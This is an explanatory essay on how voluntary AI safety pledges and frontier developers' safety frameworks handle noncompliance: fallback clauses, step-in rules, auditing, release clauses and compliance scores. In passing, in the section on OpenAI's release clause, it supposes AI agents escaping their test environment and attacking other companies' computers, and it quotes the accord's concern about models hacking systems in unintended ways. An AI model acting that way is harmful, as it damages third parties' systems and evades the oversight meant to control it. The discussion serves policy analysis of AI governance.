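# Enforcement and fallback clauses in voluntary AI safety commitments

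## What are fallback clauses and step-in rules?

On 29 September 2026, executives of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" at the White House. They endorsed four safeguards for the most capable AI models: technical controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to supervise the other three. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no consequences for breaches, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). If one of the six companies never hired an auditor, the accord contains no provision for how the other five or the government could respond.

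Contracts and treaties often include a fallback clause, which sets out in advance what applies if a party does not comply or if the agreed process fails. Some fallback clauses only allow the other parties to stop complying too. A step-in rule goes further by allowing a stronger party to act in place of the party that has not complied, or against it. Such a rule is relevant to AI safety because rival companies can promise one another a good deal but have almost no means of enforcing those promises.

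### Promises and what stands behind them

A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise that no law requires a company to make. The Biden administration obtained such commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, and *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the 2026 accord as a continuation of that approach. A voluntary commitment covers only the companies that choose to make it. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

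Most of the relevant companies are frontier developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable of the day. There are only a few frontier developers, but far more businesses deploy such models in their own products. It is an open question whether those businesses will follow rules that the developers agree on. Nvidia is a slightly unusual member of the group because its main business is selling the chips that other companies use to train models.

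Many voluntary commitments are conditional. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls them "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain dangerous capability (the tripwire), the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if it does not. In the primer's main example, the tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction, and a developer that cannot protect such a model should neither deploy nor even store it. This is a fallback clause in a weak sense, because it covers the case where the planned protections fail. But the company applies it to itself, and a company that has ignored its own tripwire will probably ignore the instruction to stop as well. A fallback clause in the full sense has to deal with that company, so its trigger, the event or finding that brings it into operation, is someone's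 failure to comply rather than the arrival of a dangerous capability.

Whether anyone can respond to such a failure depends on enforcement capacity, the ability to detect a breach and penalize whoever committed it. An evaluator working inside a company may see a breach but have no power to penalize it, while a large customer could penalize the company by leaving but has no way to know about the breach. US practice on foreign investment offers a useful standard. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may require companies to sign agreements that reduce a risk to national security, and by law those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a writer whose team negotiated such agreements, points out that the White House accord has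 the signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the safeguards. A government lawyer would strike both words because no conduct could prove them false, which leaves no way to detect a breach.

A backstop is a law, regulator or court that takes over if voluntary compliance fails, whether or not the agreement mentions it. AI companies in the United States already face several. Crowell & Moring lists state laws on transparency plans and incident reports, an Illinois law on safety audits, and investigations by federal regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs. None of these enforces the accord itself. A company that skipped its audit in Illinois would face consequences for breaking Illinois law, and whether it had signed the accord would make little difference.

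### Four things an agreement can provide

A release clause frees the other parties to an agreement from their own duties when one party fails to comply. If two shopkeepers promise each other to close on Sundays and one of them opens, the other may open too. In an AI agreement, the clause would free a company to deploy a model it had been holding back once a rival released a comparable one without protections. This spares the compliant party a loss, which makes the agreement easier to sign. However, it does not protect the public, who now face two unprotected models, and it deters the rival only if the rival valued the other company's restraint.

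Retaliation in kind means answering an injury with a similar injury. For example, a man whose neighbour blocks their shared driveway might block it himself the next morning. This can work for duties that benefit particular parties. If one developer stops sharing warnings about security flaws, the others can stop sharing theirs with it. Retaliation in kind works badly for safety. If one developer releases a model with too little testing, another would retaliate by doing the same, and most of the harm would fall on people who aren't party to the commitment.

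The parties may instead send the matter to a third party. For example, a landlord and a tenant who disagree about a deposit submit their photographs to an adjudicator, and a neutral party holding the money pays it out as the adjudicator decides. This works smoothly because the neutral party already has the money. For AI companies, the adjudicator might be an auditor, an arbitrator or a standards body. If no neutral party holds what is in dispute, someone still has to make the loser comply after the adjudicator rules on who was right.

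In the last type, a stronger party steps in. For example, a bank that financed a toll road takes control of the project when the company building it stops meeting its obligations. The World Bank's *Lender Issues* describes this as a standard right in project finance, under which lenders take over the company's position in the contract. An AI version might let a government carry out a safety test that a developer had refused to run, or block a release until the test was complete. Drafters can also combine the last two types, so that a neutral body decides whether there was a breach and a stronger party acts on the finding.

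### Why companies are not like states

Much of the thinking about agreements without a common enforcer comes from relations between states, and AI executives borrow from it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared a limit on the pace of AI development to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. The comparison helps explain the purpose of such a limit but is misleading about how it could be verified and enforced. The two superpowers could photograph each other's missile silos from orbit, and each had an arsenal to answer a breach with. In lesser disputes, states can raise tariffs or freeze assets.

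A frontier developer has no police and no power to sanction a rival, enter its data centre, read its test results or question its staff. It can complain in public, refuse to cooperate, or hire the rival's engineers. It can also sign a contract with the rival and sue for breach, but then it relies on a court for enforcement.

Companies can voluntarily give outsiders access. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices and company laptops, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow. This makes broken commitments considerably easier to detect, but the company can still withdraw access, and a company about to break a serious promise has the most reason to do so.

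Companies, unlike states, must also contend with competition law. The signers of the White House accord have said they will meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between companies to "pace" AI development. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety. That is plausible for a company's work on its own systems, but much less plausible for an agreement among companies to punish a competitor.

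Of the four kinds of fallback, developers can write release clauses themselves without much help. Retaliation mostly turns into release, and adjudication needs somebody to carry out the ruling. These limits are the reason to consider stronger parties.

### Three meanings of "stronger party"

A stronger party is one that can impose an outcome on the other. Three different relationships fit that description, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

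Governments are stronger than firms because they can issue orders that firms must obey. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had to disable both. Export-control law gave the government this power, so it did not need Anthropic's prior agreement. But a government understands a company's models less well than the company does, and it may be unwilling to act because it wants the company to move fast.

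A supplier or market leader can be stronger than a rival even without legal authority. A chip maker can stop deliveries, a cloud provider can close an account, and a developer whose model runs inside a competitor's product can end the arrangement. Such action is quick and requires no court order, but the supplier loses a customer. A market leader instead profits when a rival does badly, so other companies will suspect that any safety complaint it raises is a commercial move.

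A larger state is stronger than a smaller one when it can close its market, impose sanctions or withdraw protection. But it can only reach a developer in the smaller state indirectly, by pressing that state to act against the company. The smaller state may be unwilling or unable to do so. Both states need the capacity to enforce their demands, the larger against the smaller and the smaller against the developer.

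### The parts of a step-in rule

Lending for public works shows what a complete step-in rule contains. In a public-private partnership, a company builds and runs a road or a hospital for a public authority and borrows most of the cost. The lenders are repaid from the project's income, so they could lose heavily if the authority cancels the contract. They therefore sign a "direct agreement" with the authority. The GI Hub, an infrastructure body set up by the G20 governments, explains that under this agreement the authority will not terminate the contract until the lenders have had a chance to fix the company's breach. Such a rule has five parts: a trigger, someone who decides, a notice period, a set of permitted actions, and a way of handing control back.

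For lenders, the trigger is the company's insolvency or another serious breach of contract. Triggers differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December 2026 the signers of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of that month. A missed deadline is hard to dispute. The signers also agreed to announce a process for ensuring that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". Whether a company has failed at that is a matter of judgement, and most of the evidence is on its own servers.

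A rule must also name who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If the party accused of the breach decides, the rule will never operate. If the stronger party decides alone, it can invent a breach when it wants control for other reasons. A neutral decision-maker avoids both dangers but needs an agreed standard. The White House accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Auditors using different methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct.

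The notice period is the time between the finding and the intervention, when the company may fix the problem. A half-built road will still be there after a month's notice, but a developer can release a model in an afternoon, and nobody can recall its files once they are public. A notice period long enough to be fair to the company may therefore end too late to prevent the harm, unless the company has to hold the model back in the meantime.

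Step-in rules should limit both what the intervening party may do and what it can be held liable for. Lenders may appoint a new operator or, in extreme cases, take temporary control of the company; in the Philippines, the contract must specify the conditions and procedures, as InsiderPH's *The 'silent partners'* (2026) explains. The World Bank also asks whether the intervening party can limit its liability to what arises after the date of step-in. The UK government's guidance on Britain's version of these partnerships, *Navigating the risks of PFI project distress*, notes that public authorities may have their own step-in rights to keep a service running, but often don't use them because stepping in exposes them to greater risk or because the lenders' rights rank ahead of theirs. Lenders have a clear reason to act because their own money is in the project. If the stronger party would lose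 by stepping in, its right to do so is not a credible threat, because the other side won't expect it to act.

Drafters can most easily neglect the terms for handing control back. A government that signs a direct agreement will look closely at how long the step-in period may last and who might take over the project, according to the East Africa Law Society's *direct agreements*. The period can end with the original company back in charge, a replacement taking over, or the contract being terminated. For an AI developer, it might end when the developer passes an audit and the government lifts its block on the release. Without such a condition, a temporary intervention could continue indefinitely, and a company that foresees this has good reason not to sign.

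## What happens when a company breaks an AI safety pledge?

Governments have brokered three prominent safety pledges with AI companies: one at the White House in 2023, one at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the White House accord of September 2026. None contains a step-in rule or any other fallback clause for noncompliance. Any response to a breach has to come from outside the pledge, for example from a law that the company has also broken. The three texts differ in how easily an outsider could detect a breach and in their provisions on future law.

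### The 2023 White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Biden administration's eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect their unreleased model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, provide ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models can do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

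Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, report that the companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Such regulations would act a little like a backstop, but under this term a company that broke all eight commitments would not bring them any closer, and keeping all eight would not exempt it from them. If Congress never passes such a law, the commitments continue without a legal backstop.

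President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody revoked the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the Biden administration's request. When it announced them, that administration said it would keep reminding the companies of their duties and would act firmly to protect the public. A reminder is a very mild response to a breach, and it depends on whether the administration in office wants to give one.

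The July version of the commitments also applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release an untested model roughly as capable as GPT-4 without breaking its pledge. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model, so that the commitments also covered improved models from companies that trailed their rivals. An outsider would still have to know how a new model compares with the company's previous best before calling an untested release a breach.

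### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included several of the 2023 signers and companies from other countries, such as Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France.

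Under the Seoul text, a company's framework has to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protections, and explain what the company will do if a model reaches them. If the company cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it commits "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all. Neither White House pledge requires as much. However, the Seoul text uses the word "breach" only in connection with these thresholds. It includes a procedure for a model that crosses a threshold, but not for a company that releases the model anyway. The if-then commitments described earlier have the same gap.

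The company also sets the threshold itself. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it does not need anyone's approval. It may later change its approach if it explains the change in a public update. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons, and still comply with the text. Critics could see the change and object to it, but they would have trouble showing that the company had broken a promise.

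One of the three outcomes in the Seoul text is that organisations are "accountable" for developing AI safely. The means for achieving this are all internal: governance frameworks, assigned roles and enough resources. Companies should also publish information about how they are carrying out their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They should share the more sensitive details with trusted actors, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered.

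The stronger party receives information but no power to act on it. The sixteen organisations also do not share a home government. If Zhipu released a model above its own threshold, Britain and South Korea could do little except raise the matter with China.

The easiest breach to detect is a company's failure to publish a framework by the summit. It is much harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. The commitments set no consequence even for failing to publish, so a company could publish a year late, or never, and remain on the list of signatories.

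### What the 2026 accord asks for

The White House accord has no thresholds and no promise to hold back a model. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of control. In the first, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second, an internal team makes sure that these controls work and that any problems get fixed. In the third, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls. In the fourth, an independent board committee oversees the work, receives reports from the internal and external reviewers, and makes sure that the company fixes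 what they find.

Only the promise about hacking concerns a result outside the company. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may notice, and the failure is then fairly plain. The other layers concern the company's internal organisation. The team and the auditor both check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so it could pass with weak controls that work as designed.

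The Homeland Security News Wire article discussed earlier objects that the signers only "believe" that companies "should" do these things. The objection about "believe" is accurate but incomplete. The signers write that "we believe" every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and again that the controls and audits are critical. But the sentence about controls and audits ends with a promise that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

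It is less clear whether the accord itself uses the word "should". The word does not appear in the long quotations in The Tribune or in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), where the four layers begin with verbs such as "implement" and "empower". Lawyers use it when they describe the accord, as in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Reporters also differ on how binding the accord is. The Tribune wrote that it "mandates" the four layers, while CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* described companies as being "asked" and "urged".

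Even if the signers made a firm promise, it contains little detail. National Law Review notes that the accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, how to test, what to report, or whether to publish the results. In an example from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, a developer hires the firm that helped design its controls, agrees on a narrow scope that leaves out major risks, and receives a favourable report. It fulfils the same commitment as a developer that pays for a thorough examination.

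Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from stricter rules on who may audit, but her example is still sound. It also suggests that companies will rarely break the audit promise openly, because a company that wants to avoid scrutiny can commission an undemanding audit instead of refusing one.

Even if a competent auditor finds a serious security flaw, the developer may dispute the finding or press the auditor to narrow the scope. If the auditor stands firm, the developer still decides whether to do more testing, fix the flaw or restrict the release. The company's board committee is supposed to ensure that the problem is fixed, but as National Law Review points out, the accord does not specify what the committee must do with a serious finding.

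### Law as a possible successor

The sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" appears near the end of the accord. Crowell & Moring read this as falling short of support for legislation now. A more hopeful reading in National Law Review suggests that the accord could become a starting point. Congress could require the controls and audits, and regulators could set minimum standards for auditors.

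The companies that made commitments in 2023 expected regulation to replace those commitments, whereas the 2026 signers treat regulation as an option and promise to carry out the steps "regardless of whether this is required". Neither set of commitments makes a breach the trigger for regulation. The drafters could have included such a trigger, for example by having the signers agree to support binding rules if any of them had no auditor by a certain date. That would have given each company a reason to care whether the others complied.

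Some supporters of the accord would not see its lack of penalties as a defect. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. If the aim is for companies to work out good practice before it becomes law, vague terms have some value because they leave room to experiment. But they also mean that nobody can say with much confidence whether a company has complied.

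### The December 2026 milestones

The accord set no dates. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signers on 3 December 2026 to discuss how to carry it out, and the White House afterwards announced dates, which CNA (2026) reports. The last column of the table is an inference from the accord's terms, which do not require anyone to publish audit reports.

| Date | What each company is to do | Who could tell if it did not |
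|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its own staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company and the audit firms it approached |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Anyone |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Its own staff and its auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | Its directors |

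For most of these milestones, the public would learn of a missed date only if the company disclosed it. The White House can ask, and it has the standing to expect an answer, but the accord does not designate a federal agency to supervise compliance, so no official has the job of asking. The other signers might find out, since they have agreed to meet regularly, but they would have little to gain from exposing a rival if they were running late themselves.

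The milestones also vary in how firmly they are worded, and the weakest wording applies to the only one about compliance itself. According to the White House statement, the companies "agreed" to the December steps and "committed" to the minimum standards, but each only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. A company whose committee never meets has therefore not clearly broken that promise.

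The order of the steps is another problem. The auditor arrives a month before the company must have minimum standards for its controls, so at first there may be nothing definite to audit against. The auditor could help write the standards, but then it would be assessing its own work, the kind of conflict Desai warns about. The board committee's review is due on the same day as the standards, so it might also take place before they exist.

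CNA reports no consequence for missing any of the dates. The most likely response is a private call from an official, followed by a new date. A public response could come from the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 and that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due about 1 February 2027, a day after the last milestone. The group could name companies that had fallen behind, though its assignment, as Crowell & Moring describe it, does not include checking compliance with the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, for deceiving the public. The offence would be the false claim, so a company that missed the date and said nothing would be at less risk.

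### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments, which left the checking to outsiders. After a year, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signers about their progress, and six replied. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the first comprehensive assessment, using evidence available up to the end of 2024.

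To score the commitments, the researchers first took 30 excerpts from the text, between two and seven for each commitment, and treated each as a yes-or-no indicator. For example, the commitment on research into societal risks became four indicators, one of which was whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers independently made all 480 scoring decisions for the sixteen companies. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. If two careful readers applying the same criteria disagree about a quarter of the time, a company accused of a breach would usually have a defence.

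The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The commitments imposed no consequences for a low score.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. The July signers had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' existing business practices fit the commitments better.

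Inflection's result supports that explanation. Six of the seven July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and those six have the highest scores of all sixteen companies. Inflection, the seventh, scored only 37%, below the September average. The six are large developers that have more staff to write safety documents and face more public attention, so they might have scored well without any pledge.

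The weakest area was the security of model weights. Companies averaged 17% on it, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from insiders. The low scores are worrying because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

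These figures measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies had published themselves, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company might protect its model weights well but say nothing about it, since describing the defences could help an attacker. Some companies on the list also do little model development, so the commitment to protect weights hardly applies to them. A score of zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a company's security is poor.

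The scores can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many of them make no models that produce either. All sixteen earned a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, although it was unclear whether anyone shared information about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

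### Did the pledges change what companies did?

There is a reasonable case that the voluntary commitments had some effect. The six companies that replied to MIT Technology Review could point to red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. The eight companies in the study that make audio or image models scored an average of 84% on labelling, and many of them follow a shared technical standard. The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. Employees who favour safety work can cite a public promise when arguing over budgets, and journalists can use it to question companies.

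The opposing view is that companies complied where compliance was easy or where they had other reasons to act. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which a company that wants customers will do anyway. Fifteen of the sixteen published a list of inappropriate uses, which takes a few pages and offers some protection against complaints. Compliance fell when a promise called for outside access or real constraints. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, and only they showed red-teaming across all the risk areas named in the commitments. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority.

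Cost does not fully explain which promises companies kept. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, although a large technology firm could fund a public course for very little. Half the companies scored zero on inviting outsiders to report flaws, although such programmes are fairly cheap and only work if people know about them. The risk that outsiders will find embarrassing problems may be a better explanation than the expense. Companies did well on labelling images, which takes real engineering work. They seem to have done what already suited them and neglected promises that nobody was pressing them to keep.

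The study cannot show whether the pledge changed the companies' behaviour because it did not measure what they were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signers publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show this. A more demanding test would be a case in which keeping a promise meant delaying or cancelling a valuable model. The 2023 scores do not cover such a case because none of the 30 indicators concerns holding a model back.

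## What do companies' own policies allow when a rival does not comply?

The three government-brokered pledges have no fallback clauses, but several frontier developers' own safety policies do. These clauses let a company relax its protections if a rival builds or releases a dangerous model without adequate protections. In each case, the company that would benefit from the clause also decides whether the rival has done this.

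### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Under a footnote, if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but would also acknowledge the overall level of risk. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that arrangement with a less strict one. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the new structure, which separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from the stronger protections it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit" to following alone.

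Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports.

Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The old footnote kept the duty in force until a careless rival appeared. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead dropped the duty in advance and promised to resume it in circumstances described in an appendix on competitors.

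Those circumstances involve a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, probably because of automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will also delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

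Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has poor safeguards. Suppose three of Anthropic's competitors have highly capable models, and two of them have excellent safeguards but the third does not. Because of the third company, Anthropic would have no duty to delay until it matches the other two. It would still have to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better protection if it could do so at similar cost.

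Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Although this resembles the doubling in the policy, Anthropic could accept the estimate and still conclude that it had not reached the threshold, because the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and makes the comparison with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models.

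The policy is stricter about disclosure. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must use the report to compare its capabilities and protections with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

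This does constrain the executives, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance has a veto. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, mostly with small changes.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a more conventional release clause. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires, but only in the area where the other developer's safeguards fall short.

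OpenAI may make the change only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

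The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when a rival has published a model's files. If OpenAI's model refuses to help someone with a pathogen, that person can then use the rival's model, so the refusal may prevent little harm. This reasoning is much weaker for models that cause harm on their own initiative. If a rival's agents escape their test environment and attack other companies' computers, OpenAI's agents would add to the danger by doing the same.

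Competitors' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it does not invoke the release clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the framework does not apply the release clause's conditions to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but readers might find it hard to tell how much a rival's weak safeguards contributed to a decision.

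A rival can less easily change what counts as a dangerous capability. For biological and chemical weapons, the framework's "High" threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release in 2026 does not affect whether OpenAI's model meets it. The safeguards are less precisely defined. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying the level of assurance the safeguards should provide. Without a specified level, it is hard to check whether OpenAI remains "more protective" than a competitor.

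OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September it was still using the framework's thresholds. *Path to Astra* classified Astra as OpenAI's first model with Critical cybersecurity capability and said that this required stronger safeguards.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

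The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a broader and vaguer release clause. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many organisations had to fall short, who at Google would decide, or which protections it would loosen, and the clause did not require an announcement. Google could therefore use the clause to justify almost any departure from the framework, although it did not say that it intended to.

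Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, had a similar effect because of how it defined risk. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario if the company could not reduce the risk. If a competitor had already released a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own model did not do so uniquely. Meta's leadership would judge this in an ordinary risk assessment, so the company would not have to make or announce a separate decision to loosen a rule.

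### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

By contrast, OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

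This is the closest a developer has come to promising to defer to a stronger party. It isn't a step-in rule, because the leading project gains no power over OpenAI and cannot demand its help. It also applies when a rival succeeds and behaves well, rather than when someone breaches a commitment.

OpenAI decides whether each condition holds. It could conclude that a rival was not value-aligned because the rival released its models too freely, kept them too secret, or had unsuitable investors. The two-year estimate is equally open to judgment, since well-informed people disagree by decades about such estimates. Even if OpenAI accepted that a rival was careful and close to success, it could say that its own project was just as close. It could reach any of these conclusions in good faith, since people who have spent years on a project tend to think well of its prospects.

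OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It has recently proposed that companies slow down together instead. On 30 November 2026 it called for shared safety thresholds, partly so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. A company that planned to stop competing with a careful leader would have less need for protection from that disadvantage.

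### Does restraint by one firm make things worse?

Anthropic's argument for conditional promises is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose there are only two developers, Careful and Hasty. Over the next few years, Careful's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and Hasty's have a 4% chance, for a total of about 6%. If Careful stops, the total falls to 4%, so on these figures it should stop.

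A pause would make the world less safe only if Careful's exit raised Hasty's risk by more than two percentage points. This could happen if Hasty had been copying Careful's safety methods, or if governments had relied on Careful for information about the technology. But Hasty's risk could also fall, because it might spend longer on testing without a competitor close behind.

The argument for release therefore depends on how much influence a careful company has over its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that it has a lot. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is not a neutral source, and he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. The mechanism is plausible for practices that help with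 recruitment, but it is less clear that it works for a pause, which competitors can exploit instead of copying.

A company that pauses alone for years may lose its researchers and its influence. This argument against pausing alone is much weaker for short delays, because a company that stops for a month probably keeps most of both.

Hasty can use the same argument. It probably doesn't think of itself as hasty, and it may believe that Careful is the dangerous one. If both companies have release clauses, each can cite the other as a reason to lower its own standards.

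OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the other developer should limit how far safeguards fall. Suppose two firms, Hasty and Careful, both have that rule and start with safeguards worth 10 points. Hasty breaks its promise and drops to 6. Careful may then drop to 7, but Hasty still has the weaker safeguards, so the rule gives it no grounds for another cut. The decline stops there, although the public is less protected than before.

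The decline in safeguards may not stop if the firms misjudge each other. Suppose each thinks the other's safeguards are two points weaker than they are, and keeps its own one point above that estimate. Careful's safeguards are at 10, but Hasty estimates them at 8 and drops its own to 9. Careful then estimates Hasty's at 7 and drops to 8. After ten such cuts, one of them has no safeguards left, although both believed they were following the rule. Such underestimates are quite likely when companies disclose as little about their security as most signers of the 2023 White House commitments did.

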